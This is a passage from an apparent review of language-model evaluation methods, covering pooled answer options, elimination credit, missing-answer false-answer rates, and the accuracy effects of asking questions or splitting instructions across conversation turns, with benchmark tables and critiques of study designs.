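Suppose a model misses the swap and treats Berit as having steered at noon for 60 crowns. In the ordinary format, 60 is not an option for the noon question. Of the three options, only 45 appears in the passage, so the model picks it and is marked correct. In the pooled format, 60 is available, so the model assigns 60 to noon and 45 to the evening, and gets both wrong.

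In the ordinary format, this model gained accuracy by ruling out poor options. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* defines *elimination credit* as the difference between ordinary and pooled accuracy on the same questions. A model that works out the right amounts should score the same in both formats, as long as no option in the list correctly answers two questions.

Pooling also makes it harder to guess a whole set. With M options and N questions, a guesser has M choices for the first question, M − 1 for the second and so on, down to M − N + 1 for the last. The number of possible assignments is the product of these numbers, M!/(M − N)!, and only one assignment is right. The chance of guessing it is therefore

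(M − N)!/M!.

For the two ferry questions, this is 1 in 30, compared with 1 in 9 in the ordinary format. For five questions with four options each, it is about 1 in 1.9 million, compared with 1 in 1,024.

These odds assume that the guesser can't tell which options belong to which question, but the wording often reveals this. On QuALITY, between 82% and 97% of a model's choices came from the question's own four options, whereas random choice would give 20%. A guesser who recognised all the original groups of options would again have odds of 1 in 1,024.

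An earlier paper, *A Theoretically Grounded Benchmark for Semantic Evaluation of Machine Common Sense* (Santos, Shen and colleagues, 2022), also merged options, but did so to make its benchmark larger. The questions are about a woman called Chloe who is planning a trip to Europe, and they fall into categories such as time, space and emotions. Each question first had its own options. These were then merged within each category, so that a question about Chloe's feelings came with every emotion word written for that category. Several options could be right, and the model judged each option separately as suitable or not. Using an option for one question therefore didn't rule it out for another, and the F1 score was based on single judgments rather than whole sets. The best of the four models scored 60.3%, against 79.9% for people.

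### What pooling does to the scores

*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* applied pooling to eight benchmarks and tested 18 models with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. QuALITY had 300 groups, each with five questions and 20 options. The table shows six of the eleven models.

| Model | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, pooled | Elimination credit | All-correct rate, ordinary | All-correct rate, pooled |
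|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.5% | 92.3% | 3.2 points | 78.7% | 68.3% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 86.3% | 74.6% | 11.7 points | 49.0% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.7% | 69.0% | 13.7 points | 38.0% | 17.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.6% | 56.2% | 20.4 points | 28.3% | 7.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.1% | 58.3% | 14.8 points | 21.7% | 7.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.4% | 46.7% | 23.7 points | 20.0% | 3.7% |

Every model lost accuracy on every benchmark. Weaker models generally lost more, so pooling increased the gap between the best and worst models on QuALITY from 25 to 46 points.

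Pooling sometimes changed the models' ranking as well. In the ordinary format, gpt-oss-120b scored 3.5 points above Gemma 3 12B, but in the pooled format it scored 2.1 points below. This reversal is uncertain, because grouping the questions differently can move a score by up to three points. InternVL3-8B changed rank more clearly, falling from fourth to last among nine models on the image benchmark MMMU-Pro after losing 17.5 points. Rankings in the two formats were similar on the text benchmarks, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.97, and less similar on the image and video benchmarks, with correlations of 0.65 to 0.82.

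### Elimination or a harder format?

Pooling changes three things: the model receives the questions together instead of alone, it chooses from a longer list of options, and that list includes options from other questions. Any of these changes could lower accuracy, but only the third removes the benefit of eliminating poor options.

One control experiment kept the questions, the right answers and the length of the option list, but replaced every wrong option with the right answer to a question from another group. All eleven text models then scored at least as well on QuALITY as in the ordinary format. Five models averaged 75.8% in the ordinary format, 59.6% with pooling and 84.2% with the unrelated options. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* concludes that handling many questions and options in one prompt does not reduce accuracy.

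This conclusion is too broad. The replacement options come from other stories, so a model can easily rule out most of them. The experiment shows that a long list is not a problem when the wrong options are obviously wrong, but it doesn't show that a model can compare plausible options as carefully in a list of 20 as in a list of four.

Another control kept each question's own wrong options but grouped questions from different passages. On RACE, the same five models averaged 89.1% in the ordinary format, 71.6% when the grouped questions shared a passage and 77.5% when they came from different passages. Related questions therefore explain about a third of the 17.5-point loss. The models still lost 11.6 points when the passages differed, even though options about another passage should be easy to discard. The longer list of options or having four passages in one prompt may explain this.

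On QuALITY, accuracy fell to 38.7% when the questions came from different articles. But each prompt then contained five long articles, so this result provides little evidence about the options.

The models' choices on QuALITY also suggest that elimination is only part of the explanation. Models chose another question's option on at most 18% of questions. Even if Qwen2.5-7B would have answered all of those questions correctly in the ordinary format, they would explain only 18 of the 23.7 points it lost. Most of the remaining loss must have come from choosing worse among a question's own four options. Elimination fits the results of stronger models better. When Gemini 3.6 Flash chose one of a question's own options, it was right 90.2% of the time, close to its ordinary accuracy of 91.6%, so most of its loss came from choosing other questions' options.

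The elimination credit therefore probably overstates how much weak models gain from elimination. A more direct test would put the five questions in one prompt but leave each with its own four options. Comparing the results with those from asking each question alone would show the effect of answering the questions together, and comparing them with the pooled format would show the effect of merging the options. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* doesn't include this condition.

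### Options that fit two questions

Merging the options can cause a correct choice to be marked wrong. Suppose another question on the ferry passage has the right answer "less than Ada earned". That option also correctly answers the question about the noon crossing, since Clara earned 45 crowns and Ada earned 50, but the answer key accepts only "45 crowns". The benchmark's writers checked each question only against its own options.

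*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* gave three models the passage, the question, the pooled list of options and the right answer, and asked whether any other option was also fully correct. It flagged a question if at least two models named one. On QuALITY, it flagged 113 of 1,500 questions, or 7.5%. In 36 of these, the models named the right answer to another question, and in the other 77 they named an option meant to be wrong. A single flagged question affects its whole group, and only 72.3% of the groups had none.

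In these remaining groups, Gemini 3.6 Flash had a pooled all-correct rate of 56.2%, compared with 52.0% in all groups. Ambiguous options may have lowered its score a little. But Gemini 3.6 Flash was one of the three screening models, so the screen tended to remove questions where it preferred another option. Human checks of the flagged questions would show how many are ambiguous.

The rule against using an option twice could also give models a new way to answer by elimination. If a ferry set asked who steered each of the three crossings, the pooled list would contain three names, and a model that answered two correctly would have only one name left for the third. This seems to matter little on QuALITY, where allowing models to reuse options changed their scores by less than three points.

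### When the right answer is missing

A tester can also delete some right answers from the pooled list. If "45 crowns" is deleted from the ferry list, the right response to the noon question is "none", although 60, 30 and 90 crowns remain. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* deleted two of the five right answers in every QuALITY group and told the models they could write "none", without saying how often that would be right. The *false-answer rate* is the share of these unanswerable questions that a model answers anyway.

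Gemini 3.8 Flash had the lowest false-answer rate, answering 16.7% of the unanswerable questions. Seven of the eight models with downloadable weights answered between 87% and 100% of them. Accuracy is a poor predictor of this rate. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite both answered about 75% of the remaining questions correctly, but their false-answer rates were 27.8% and 69.8%.

The same models did better when each question came alone with only a few options. One version of this format allowed "none" in the instructions, as the pooled format did, and the other included an option stating that none of the answers was correct.

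| Model | False answers, pooled | False answers alone, "none" in the instructions | False answers alone, "none" as an option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 16.7% | 12.0% | 10.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 69.8% | 30.0% | 24.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 87.7% | 57.2% | 44.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.3% | 77.7% | 52.2% |

A high false-answer rate in the pooled format thus depends partly on how the test is set up. A longer list contains more plausible wrong answers, and a model that has to match questions with answers may tend to give every question one. With the printed option, however, ten of the eleven models also declined more questions that did have an answer.

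Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best model, lost accuracy because it was cautious when some answers were missing from the pooled list. Of the questions whose answers were still in the list, it declined 20.3% and answered 75.8% correctly, compared with 92.3% when no answers were missing. It handled all five questions correctly in 30% of the groups, and five of the eleven models did not do so in any group.

### How independent are the answers?

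*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* reports both accuracy and all-correct rates, so we can use the product rule to check whether mistakes on the same passage tend to occur together. On QuALITY in the ordinary format, they hardly do. Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 95.5% of questions correctly, so the rule predicts an all-correct rate of 0.955 to the fifth power, or 79.4%. The actual rate was 78.7%. For Qwen3-32B, the rule predicts 38.7%, and the actual rate was 38.0%. Some weaker models had higher all-correct rates than the rule predicts, but by no more than 3.5 percentage points.

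Pooling might make the answers depend on each other, because the model writes them in one reply and an option used for the wrong question is no longer available for the right one. The paper's test of different set sizes, which used a separate grouping of the QuALITY questions, lets us check this. These are its pooled results for Qwen3-32B.

| Questions per set | Accuracy | All-correct rate, product rule | All-correct rate, actual |
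|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 69.5% | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| 4 | 67.8% | 21.1% | 24.6% |
| 5 | 65.7% | 12.2% | 16.7% |
| 6 | 63.9% | 6.8% | 9.0% |

The actual rate is higher than the prediction at every size, so right answers tend to fall in the same sets, but only weakly. In the statistical model that Bowyer and colleagues use for grouped questions, an actual rate of 16.7% against a predicted 12.2% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.07 between answers in the same set. In the main experiment, which also had five questions per set, the difference for the same language model was smaller, at 17.3% against a predicted 15.6%.

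The table also shows that the all-correct rate can fall sharply when individual questions become only slightly harder. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* recommends larger sets to keep a benchmark difficult as models improve. From three questions to six, the all-correct rate of Qwen3-32B fell by almost three quarters, but its accuracy fell by less than six points. Most of the added difficulty comes from requiring more right answers at once, since the product rule would have lowered the all-correct rate to 11% even if accuracy had stayed at 69.5%.

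A model's all-correct rate can exceed the product rule's prediction even when the questions share no context. MMLU-Pro has exam questions without a passage, grouped here into sets of three from the same broad category. Gemma 3 27B answered 47.8% of the questions correctly in the ordinary format, where it saw each one alone. The product rule predicts an all-correct rate of 10.9%, but the actual rate was 16.0%. This difference is larger than the one Qwen3-32B showed on sets about a single article, and it probably arises because Gemma knows some subjects better than others.

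The near-independence on QuALITY fits how its questions were written, since each was meant to be answerable without the others. A chain such as the ferry set, where one misreading can make three answers wrong, should depart further from the product rule. The departure should be largest when a wrong answer stays in the model's context while it answers the next question.

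## Experiments that ask the questions one turn at a time

When questions come one turn at a time, a model can focus on each one, but its earlier answers can supply results it needs or mistakes it then repeats. In the experiments below, each turn contains a complete question. The difficulty is different when a user reveals the requirements of a single task gradually, because the model has to reply before it knows everything the user wants.

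### Olympiad problems solved part by part

*ScienceArena* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) turned 13 physics, chemistry and biology olympiad papers into a benchmark. Many of the problems have parts that depend on the results of earlier parts. Four models attempted problems from four of the contests in two ways. They either received the whole problem and wrote a single solution, or answered one part at a time with their own uncorrected earlier answers in view. Each cell of the table gives the score for the single solution, then the score for answering part by part.

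| Model | International physics (of 30) | International chemistry (of 60) | Chinese chemistry (of 100) | Chinese physics (of 320) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22.84, 25.67 | 45.52, 48.43 | 52.87, 57.12 | 234.1, 271.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.19, 27.30 | 42.02, 46.45 | 50.94, 57.44 | 242.4, 302.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.80, 25.63 | 33.52, 33.98 | 39.48, 46.59 | 285.6, 289.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.90, 22.73 | 31.15, 41.68 | 36.45, 49.61 | 251.0, 273.0 |

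In all 16 comparisons, models scored higher when working part by part, by an average of about 9% of full marks. The gains varied a lot. In international chemistry, Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 31.15 to 41.68 points, while GPT-5.5 rose only from 33.52 to 33.98.

Some of the small gains may be chance. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the 2026 chemistry olympiad several times, GPT-5.5's total varied by 1.5 points and Claude's by almost 5. The benchmark's main results also come from part-by-part solving, but they sometimes differ widely from the table. In the main results, GPT-5.5 scored 270.3 in Chinese physics, below the 285.6 it scored when it answered in one reply. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 72.28 in Chinese chemistry, almost 15 points more than in the comparison. The settings or the grading may have changed between the two sets of runs. The evidence therefore supports the direction of the effect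 much better than its size for any one model and exam.

### Credit after an earlier mistake

In a chain of questions, a candidate can lose marks several times for one mistake. Olympiad graders reduce this penalty with error-forward credit, accepting a later step that follows correctly from an earlier wrong one. If a candidate wrongly says that Berit steered the ferry at noon, such a grader would give credit for 60 crowns as her pay, although the right answer is 45. Under WestEd's rule for two-part questions, by contrast, Part B earns nothing unless Part A is correct.

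In ScienceArena, a language model grades the answers against the official marking schemes. It may give error-forward credit only if the candidate commits to a concrete and coherent intermediate result and the later reasoning follows from it. The rule comes from the notes of olympiad medallists who graded earlier models by hand. In one chemistry problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept using the wrong carbon skeleton and gave no valid path from it to the later products, so the medallists gave the model no marks for three compounds in a row.

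For each part, the grading model receives the question, the official solution, the marking scheme and the candidate's reply. A reply of "60 crowns" would probably earn nothing because it doesn't show where the number came from, whereas "Berit steered at noon, so 60 crowns" could earn credit.

Error-forward credit affects the comparison because it removes the penalty for some carried mistakes, which are the main danger of working part by part. A strict answer key might produce smaller gains. Even with lenient grading, GPT-5 got zero on two consecutive parts of one physics problem after overlooking a constraint on the total force, despite writing detailed equations.

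### Could longer answers explain the gain?

Zhao and colleagues suggest that models do better answering one part at a time because each part gets their full attention. A simpler possibility is that the models write more, since a model that answers five parts in five replies can reason at length in each. ScienceArena does not report how many tokens each method used or compare the methods at equal output length, so extra output could account for some or all of the gain.

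Other experiments make this plausible. When Pan and colleagues put several unrelated problems in one prompt, models often spent much of their reasoning on the first problem and sometimes skipped others. Separate turns prevent both. They also make a failure easy to repair, as when ScienceArena retries an empty or incomplete reply up to five times. And the marking schemes give marks for visible steps, which a longer reply is more likely to contain.

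Two more conditions would help to identify the cause. In one, the model would write a single reply with a separate stretch of reasoning for each part, using as many tokens in total as it does when answering part by part. In the other, it would answer part by part with its earlier answers deleted, so it would have to rederive any earlier result it needed. If the first condition matched the original part-by-part score, longer reasoning would be enough to explain the gain. If the second scored well below the original, access to the earlier answers would explain some of the gain.

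### Conversations that lower the score

Early tests of conversation, such as MT-Eval (2024), mostly used short dialogues and basic instructions, according to *MARS-Bench* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025). Two later benchmarks compare more closely how models perform with and without a conversation, and both find that models perform worse with one.

*KnowMT-Bench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) starts from 801 questions on medicine, finance and law and puts one to four lead-in questions before each. The model answers all of them in order, but only the last answer is scored. The model also gets the same final question on its own. The score is an F1 that combines the share of the answer's statements that the reference answer supports with the share of reference facts that the answer covers.

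Most models did worse after the lead-in questions. Qwen-2.5-7B fell from 19.9% to 17.7% and used 544 tokens per correct fact instead of 367. The larger Qwen-2.5-32B fell only from 22.9% to 22.1%. A longer history made answers wordier but had little effect on how factual they were, so Chen and colleagues looked at whether the content of the earlier answers caused the drop.

They first took 100 finance questions and replaced Qwen-2.5-7B's earlier answers with ones that people had written and checked against evidence. The model then answered the final question better than it did in the ordinary conversation, and better than when it got that question alone. A conversation therefore doesn't in itself make answers worse. But the checked answers may also have contained facts that belonged in the final answer, so the improvement may not come only from removing mistakes.

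In the next experiment, Chen and colleagues chose 85 questions that GPT-4o answered well when they were asked alone, and changed only the content of the turn before the final question. That turn contained correct but irrelevant information, an irrelevant error or a relevant error. Accuracy fell at each step in that order, and relevant errors reduced it by far the most. Some drop from the original accuracy is expected, because GPT-4o may have answered a few of the chosen questions correctly by luck. This selection effect can't explain the differences between the three conditions, because they all used the same questions.

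Chen and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.36 between the quality of intermediate and final answers in ordinary conversations. This is much weaker evidence than the planted errors that mistakes carry over from one answer to the next, because a model that knows little about a branch of tax law will answer both questions badly even if it never sees its first answer.

### The same match in one turn or twenty

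MARS-Bench uses written play-by-play records of basketball and ice hockey matches. In one experiment, Yang and colleagues gave models the same records either as one long text or as a conversation of 20 turns. Thirteen of 19 models scored lower with the conversation, but the median change was a loss of only 1.7 points. Only a few models had large losses. OpenAI's o1 fell from 81.4% to 63.3%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at about 92%.

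Yang and colleagues suggest that the special markers between turns draw the model's attention away from the content. They support this with pictures of attention in Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. This is weak evidence about o1, whose attention they couldn't inspect. The explanation must also be consistent with the results of the six models that did slightly better with the markers.

Another experiment had the opposite result. The models received the records of each quarter of the match over 1, 10 or 20 turns and had to report the current score after each turn. Seventeen of 19 models were more accurate with 20 turns than with one, and GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 5% to 77%. With 20 turns, a model can add a few points to its last total instead of adding up every basket at once. The comparison overstates the benefit of more turns because the 20-turn average includes early reports, when there is little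 to add up.

The two exceptions were versions of o3-mini, which made early mistakes and then built on them. At its medium reasoning setting, o3-mini fell from 40% to 32%. A running total makes each step easier but carries every mistake into the next one, so whether it helps depends on how often a model gets a step wrong.

This also helps explain why ScienceArena's results differ from those of the studies that find losses. Solving an olympiad problem part by part divides a large task into smaller ones, as keeping a running score does. In KnowMT-Bench and in the comparison of one text with 20 turns, the final question takes as much work in both formats, so the model has the disadvantages of a conversation without the benefit of a smaller task.

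### Four ways to use an earlier turn

*When History Helps and Hurts* (Sun, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models that accept images, sound or both on a benchmark called ReTurn. The benchmark separates cases in which an earlier turn supplies the question from cases in which it supplies the evidence. Suppose a user shows a clip of a red ferry and asks what colour it is, then shows another clip and asks the same about that one. The model has to keep the question but look at the new clip. If the user instead shows a second clip and asks something about the first, the model has to ignore the second.

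Each case has an easy and a hard version with the same target question, clip and correct answer. The last column gives the median accuracy for open-ended questions in five-turn conversations.

| Name | What the model must do | What the other clip suggests | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconfirm | apply an earlier question to the new clip | the same answer | 79.5% |
| Reground | apply an earlier question to the new clip | a different answer | 48.5% |
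| Retrieve | answer a new question about an earlier clip | no strong rival answer | 78.9% |
| Rebind | answer a new question about an earlier clip | a plausible wrong answer | 19.9% |

Across conversations of both lengths, the models' median accuracy was 93.7% when they got the question and the right clip directly, and 72.3% in conversation. The median loss was 6.8 points with two turns and 34.5 with five, but the longer conversations also used partly different material.

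Some scores also rose, mostly in the easy versions. With two turns, Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni gained 2.4 points on Reconfirm. A model can pass that task by repeating its earlier answer, so the gain doesn't show that it used the new clip. A single model can also be much better at one task than another. In five-turn conversations, StepAudio 3 scored 99.0% on Reground but 51.9% on Rebind.

Forgetting the earlier question explains only some of the errors. Qwen3-Omni could repeat the question in 96.8% of Reground tests but answered correctly in only 81.8%. Restating the question in the last turn raised accuracy to 95.2%. Removing the outdated answer from the history was less effective and lowered accuracy for two of the three models tested, so a wrong or outdated answer in the history is not always what causes a model's errors.

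For Rebind, Sun and colleagues replaced only the distracting clip. Qwen3-Omni's accuracy fell only slightly, from 52.6% to 51.7%, but the share of its answers that matched the content of the replacement clip rose from 0.1% to 36.5%. The model was often answering the question using the wrong clip, which can't be seen from accuracy alone.

The multiple-choice version also requires the model to carry over the answer options and their letters. In one set of Reground tests, restating only the options raised Qwen3-Omni's accuracy from 57.8% to 99.2%, far more than restating only the question did. A turn-by-turn benchmark that doesn't repeat its options may partly measure recall of which letter went with which option.

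ReTurn is better suited to showing how models fail than how often they fail in ordinary use. During development, Sun and colleagues mainly used Qwen3-Omni to look for questions that models could answer directly and that showed a measurable effect of conversation history, so large losses are partly a result of that search.

### Unrelated problems in one conversation

Earlier turns in a conversation can change a model's accuracy even when they contain nothing useful. *Can Computation from Earlier Problems Help LLMs Solve New Ones?* (He, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested three small Qwen models on conversations of four unrelated problems. Each problem appeared once in each position across the conversations, and the models also attempted each problem alone.

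The effect depended on the benchmark. On AIME 2025, a set of competition maths problems, Qwen3.5-4B scored 60.8% when questions were asked alone and averaged 40.6% in the second to fourth turns. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, the same model's score rose from 63.6% to 75.3%. On MATH-500, none of the three models' scores changed by much more than a point.

The earlier problems can't have supplied answers to the later ones. One possible explanation is that a conversation changes how long a model reasons. In four AIME conversations that He and colleagues timed, Qwen3.5-4B wrote 9% fewer tokens than when it solved the same problems separately. Shorter reasoning could hurt on hard maths and help on GPQA, where a much lower limit on reply length could cut off long answers. Four conversations are too few to confirm this explanation.

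He and colleagues then grouped the later answers by whether the first answer in the conversation was right. The first two rows of the table give their pooled results for three maths benchmarks. The other rows add up their counts for AIME and GPQA alone.

| Problems | First answer | Later problems, solved alone | Later problems, in conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All maths | right | 94.0% | 93.4% |
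| All maths | wrong | 80.1% | 60.4% |
| AIME only | right | 59.0% | 49.5% |
| AIME only | wrong | 53.6% | 26.3% |
| GPQA | right | 64.0% | 72.8% |
| GPQA | wrong | 63.2% | 68.0% |

In the maths conversations, accuracy on later problems was 33 points lower after a wrong first answer than after a right one. The wrong answer doesn't explain the whole gap, because accuracy on the same later problems already differed by 14 points when the models solved each one on its own. Conversations with a wrong first answer usually consist of hard problems. AIME problems accounted for a third of the later answers after a wrong first answer, but only 3% after a right one.

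The other 19 points depend on the conversation, and the gap remains within AIME, where the conversation lowered accuracy by 27 points after a wrong answer and by 9 or 10 after a right one. This doesn't establish that the models copied a mistake. Qwen3-4B Instruct, whose full written solutions stay in the conversation, got 283 of 300 later MATH-500 problems right after a wrong first answer, the same number as when it solved them alone. Most of the loss came from the two Qwen3.5 models, which reason in a hidden block before they answer. If such a model doesn't finish reasoning, its earlier message is empty. Some of the "wrong answers" may therefore have been blanks, and an unanswered question in the conversation could hurt later answers in other ways. On GPQA, the conversation raised accuracy even after a wrong answer.

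### Separating carried mistakes from difficulty

An experiment that puts reference answers in the history, as the CoQA experiments do, can't show mistakes carried from one question to the next, because the model never sees its own wrong answers. Such mistakes can occur when the history contains the model's own answers, but their effect is hard to separate from the difficulty of the questions. In the ferry example, a model that has named Berit may get the pay question wrong because it relies on that answer or because it overlooks the swap again.

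A tester can separate the two by keeping the model, the passage and the wording of the questions fixed and changing only the earlier answer. The tester first asks the noon question many times and keeps some right and some wrong replies. The tester then puts one of these replies, chosen at random, into the conversation history and asks for the pay of the sister who steered at noon. If the pay answer is right more often after "Clara" than after "Berit", the earlier reply must have caused the difference.

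Suppose that in ordinary conversations a model gets the pay question right 90% of the time after it has named Clara and 20% after it has named Berit, and that these figures are 85% and 35% when the earlier reply is chosen at random. The gap is 70 points in ordinary conversations and 50 with random replies, so the earlier answer causes 50 of the 70 points. The other 20 arise because the model tends to fail on both questions for the same reason.

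The wrong pay answers are also informative. After "Berit", an answer of 60 crowns follows correctly from the mistake and would earn error-forward credit. An answer of 45 means the model ignored or corrected the mistake, and 50, which is Ada's pay, means it made another one. A test that records only right and wrong would mark both 60 and 50 as wrong, even though 60 is consistent with "Berit" and 50 is not.

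This design works only for questions that a model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong. For easier questions, the tester has to write the wrong answers, as Chen and colleagues did, and a model may be better or worse at spotting these errors than its own. Their two experiments come close to the full design, but one planted errors in GPT-4o's history and the other gave Qwen-2.5-7B checked answers, on different questions. Giving both kinds of history to one model on the same questions would allow a direct comparison. A similar experiment by He and colleagues used unrelated problems. It paired each of 128 maths problems with two groups of 32 different histories, but studied the models' internal states rather than their accuracy.

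## Experiments that spread one task's information over several turns

A user might ask which sister steered the ferry at noon, then supply the passage one sentence at a time. After the sentence about the rota, a model may answer "Berit", but it has to change its answer to "Clara" when the user mentions the swap. The conversation contains only one question, but the model can't answer it reliably until it has combined facts from several turns.

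Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) built a test of this situation that several later studies reuse. Their paper, *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, first released in 2025, won a Best Paper Award at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, according to Microsoft's page for the released code, *Lost in Conversation*. They gave 15 models about 600 instructions from existing benchmarks, each one either whole or piece by piece. On average, the models lost 39% of their score when the information came piece by piece.

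The first message in these tasks leaves out facts the model needs, so the 39% is not an estimate of what happens when a benchmark asks a series of complete questions, as ScienceArena does.

### Cutting up an instruction

One of the instructions is a school maths problem. Jay wants 60 snowballs for a fight with his sister. He can make 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he will need. Eight snowballs melt per hour, so the pile grows by 12 an hour and reaches 60 after 5 hours.

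Laban and colleagues split this problem into five pieces, which they call shards:

1. How long will it take Jay to get ready?
2. He is preparing for a snowball fight with his sister.
3. He makes 20 snowballs an hour.
4. He wants 60.
5. Two melt every 15 minutes.

The first piece always states the goal. Each of the others adds one fact, and they have to make sense in any order. A language model split and reworded the instructions. Laban and colleagues dropped instructions that gave fewer than three pieces. They also tested a model on all the pieces in one message, both in order and shuffled, and dropped the instruction if either score was below 80% of the model's score on the original. Two of the researchers then reviewed every remaining instruction by hand.

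They used the pieces to create five conditions.

| Condition | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| FULL | the original instruction in one message |
| CONCAT | all the pieces as a list in one message |
| SHARDED | one piece per turn |
| RECAP | the same as SHARDED, then a final message that repeats every piece |
| SNOWBALL | one new piece per turn, together with all the earlier ones |

In FULL and CONCAT, the model has all the numbers from the start and can calculate 60/12 = 5 hours. In SHARDED, the first message contains only the question of how long Jay needs, so a careful model would request more information. Suppose the model instead answers 60/20 = 3 hours as soon as it has the rate and the target. When a later message mentions the melting, the model should start again. If it adjusts its old answer, it may calculate that 24 snowballs melt in three hours and that replacing them takes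 another 1.2 hours. The result, 4.2 hours, is wrong because snowballs keep melting while Jay replaces the others.

GPT-4o-mini plays the user. It receives all the pieces and the conversation so far, picks the piece that fits best, and rewords it slightly. If the tested model asks how fast Jay works, for example, the simulated user can reply with the rate. It rarely tells the model that an answer is wrong. The conversation ends when the model gives a right answer or the pieces run out, and only the best answer counts. This scoring favours SHARDED, where a model can have several attempts, over FULL, where it has one. Laban and colleagues checked several hundred conversations by hand and found that simulation errors disadvantaged the tested model in fewer than 2%.

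### How much the models lost

The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models in the study. The first four rows give the percentage of right answers, and the last two give quality scores out of 100.

| Task | What the model writes | FULL | CONCAT | SHARDED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | a Python function | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| Database | a database query | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
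| Actions | commands to other software | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| Math | the answer to a school problem | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |
| Data-to-text | a caption for a table | 54.8 | 56.9 | 46.2 |
| Summary | a summary of documents, with citations | 31.2 | 31.8 | 24.9 |

All 15 models scored lower in SHARDED than in FULL on every task they attempted, except that Cohere's Command-A scored 27.9 on table captions in SHARDED and 27.7 in FULL. The average loss ranged from 34% for Llama 4 Scout to almost 50% for OLMo-2-13B. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost 36% and 39%, so extended reasoning did not prevent the loss.

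Each model attempted each instruction ten times in each of these three conditions. If the N attempts receive scores S₁ to S_N, the study's three measures are

average performance P = (S₁ + … + S_N) / N

aptitude A = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability U = 90th percentile − 10th percentile.

Aptitude is a model's score in its best runs, and unreliability is the gap between its best and worst runs. Laban and colleagues calculated both for each instruction and averaged the results. Aptitude was about 15% lower in SHARDED than in FULL (65 versus 76 points), and unreliability was 112% higher (about 50 versus 24 points).

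The small fall in aptitude means that models can still solve most of the instructions some of the time, though they may often fail on them. On four of the six tasks, an answer scores either 100 (right) or 0 (wrong). If a model solves one of these instructions in all ten runs with FULL but in only five with SHARDED, its aptitude stays at 100 while its unreliability rises from 0 to 100.

Less random sampling did not solve the problem. Laban and colleagues lowered GPT-4o's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, from 1 to 0. Its unreliability in FULL fell from 17.8 to 2.8. In SHARDED it was still 29.7, even with the simulated user's temperature also at 0. A model's output can still vary slightly at temperature 0, and one different word early in a conversation can change the rest of it.

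### What CONCAT rules out

Information lost or made harder to understand by splitting the instruction explains little of the 39% loss, because CONCAT uses the same pieces as SHARDED and models still kept 95.1% of their FULL score on average. Some of the smaller models were more sensitive to the wording and lost between 8% and 14% in CONCAT.

CONCAT can't show which part of the conversation causes the rest of the loss. To test whether models have trouble whenever information comes in several messages, Laban and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translate ten-sentence documents from German, with two new sentences per turn. Neither model did worse than when it received the whole document at once. Several turns are therefore not enough to cause a loss when the model can complete each part separately. It can't do that in the snowball problem, because a new fact changes the whole answer.

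Whether a task is spread over more than one turn matters more than how many turns it is spread over. Laban and colleagues compared versions of 31 instructions split into one to eight pieces. GPT-4o's unreliability rose from 19 points with one piece to 49 with two and 71 with eight. GPT-4o-mini's rose from 32 with one piece to 45 with two and 56 with eight.

RECAP and SNOWBALL test whether reminders help. These are the average scores on the four tasks with right and wrong answers.

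| Model | FULL | CONCAT | SHARDED | SNOWBALL | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 61.8 | 66.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 65.3 | 76.6 |

The RECAP result is good evidence that the earlier conversation makes the model's final answer worse. RECAP's last message contains everything in the CONCAT prompt, and the model also keeps credit for any correct answer it gave earlier. If the earlier turns had no effect on the last answer, the model should score at least as high on RECAP as on CONCAT. But GPT-4o scored 14 points lower on RECAP, even though the final message stated that its previous answers were wrong.

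Laban and colleagues also told GPT-4o that the user might leave out information and that it could ask questions, but its average score in SHARDED rose by only one point.

### Models from GPT-5 onward

Laban's team later repeated the six tasks with newer models. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* (February 2026), the loss shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10–20% on Python tasks. The improvement may be smaller, because The Decoder describes the new figure as comparing SHARDED with CONCAT, whereas the 39% is relative to FULL. Relative to CONCAT, the original loss was about 36%.

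*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), from the same month, reported a larger loss for a newer model, GPT-5.2. On the four tasks with right and wrong answers, it averaged 91.1% in FULL and 48.5% in SHARDED, a loss of 47%. This doesn't contradict the 33%, because these tasks tend to show larger losses than the other two. Liu and colleagues presented the pieces in a fixed, logical order, so a confusing order is unlikely to have caused the loss.

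### Early guesses

Laban and colleagues think models answer too early, fill in missing details with assumptions and then rely on them. In the code and maths conversations, models averaged 30.9 points when their first attempt at an answer came in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth.

This comparison doesn't establish that waiting helps, because models may answer early more often on some kinds of problem than on others. The measurement may also be flawed. A conversation ends as soon as the model answers correctly, so if Laban and colleagues counted only the turns that took place, every correct first answer would fall in the last turn and count as late.

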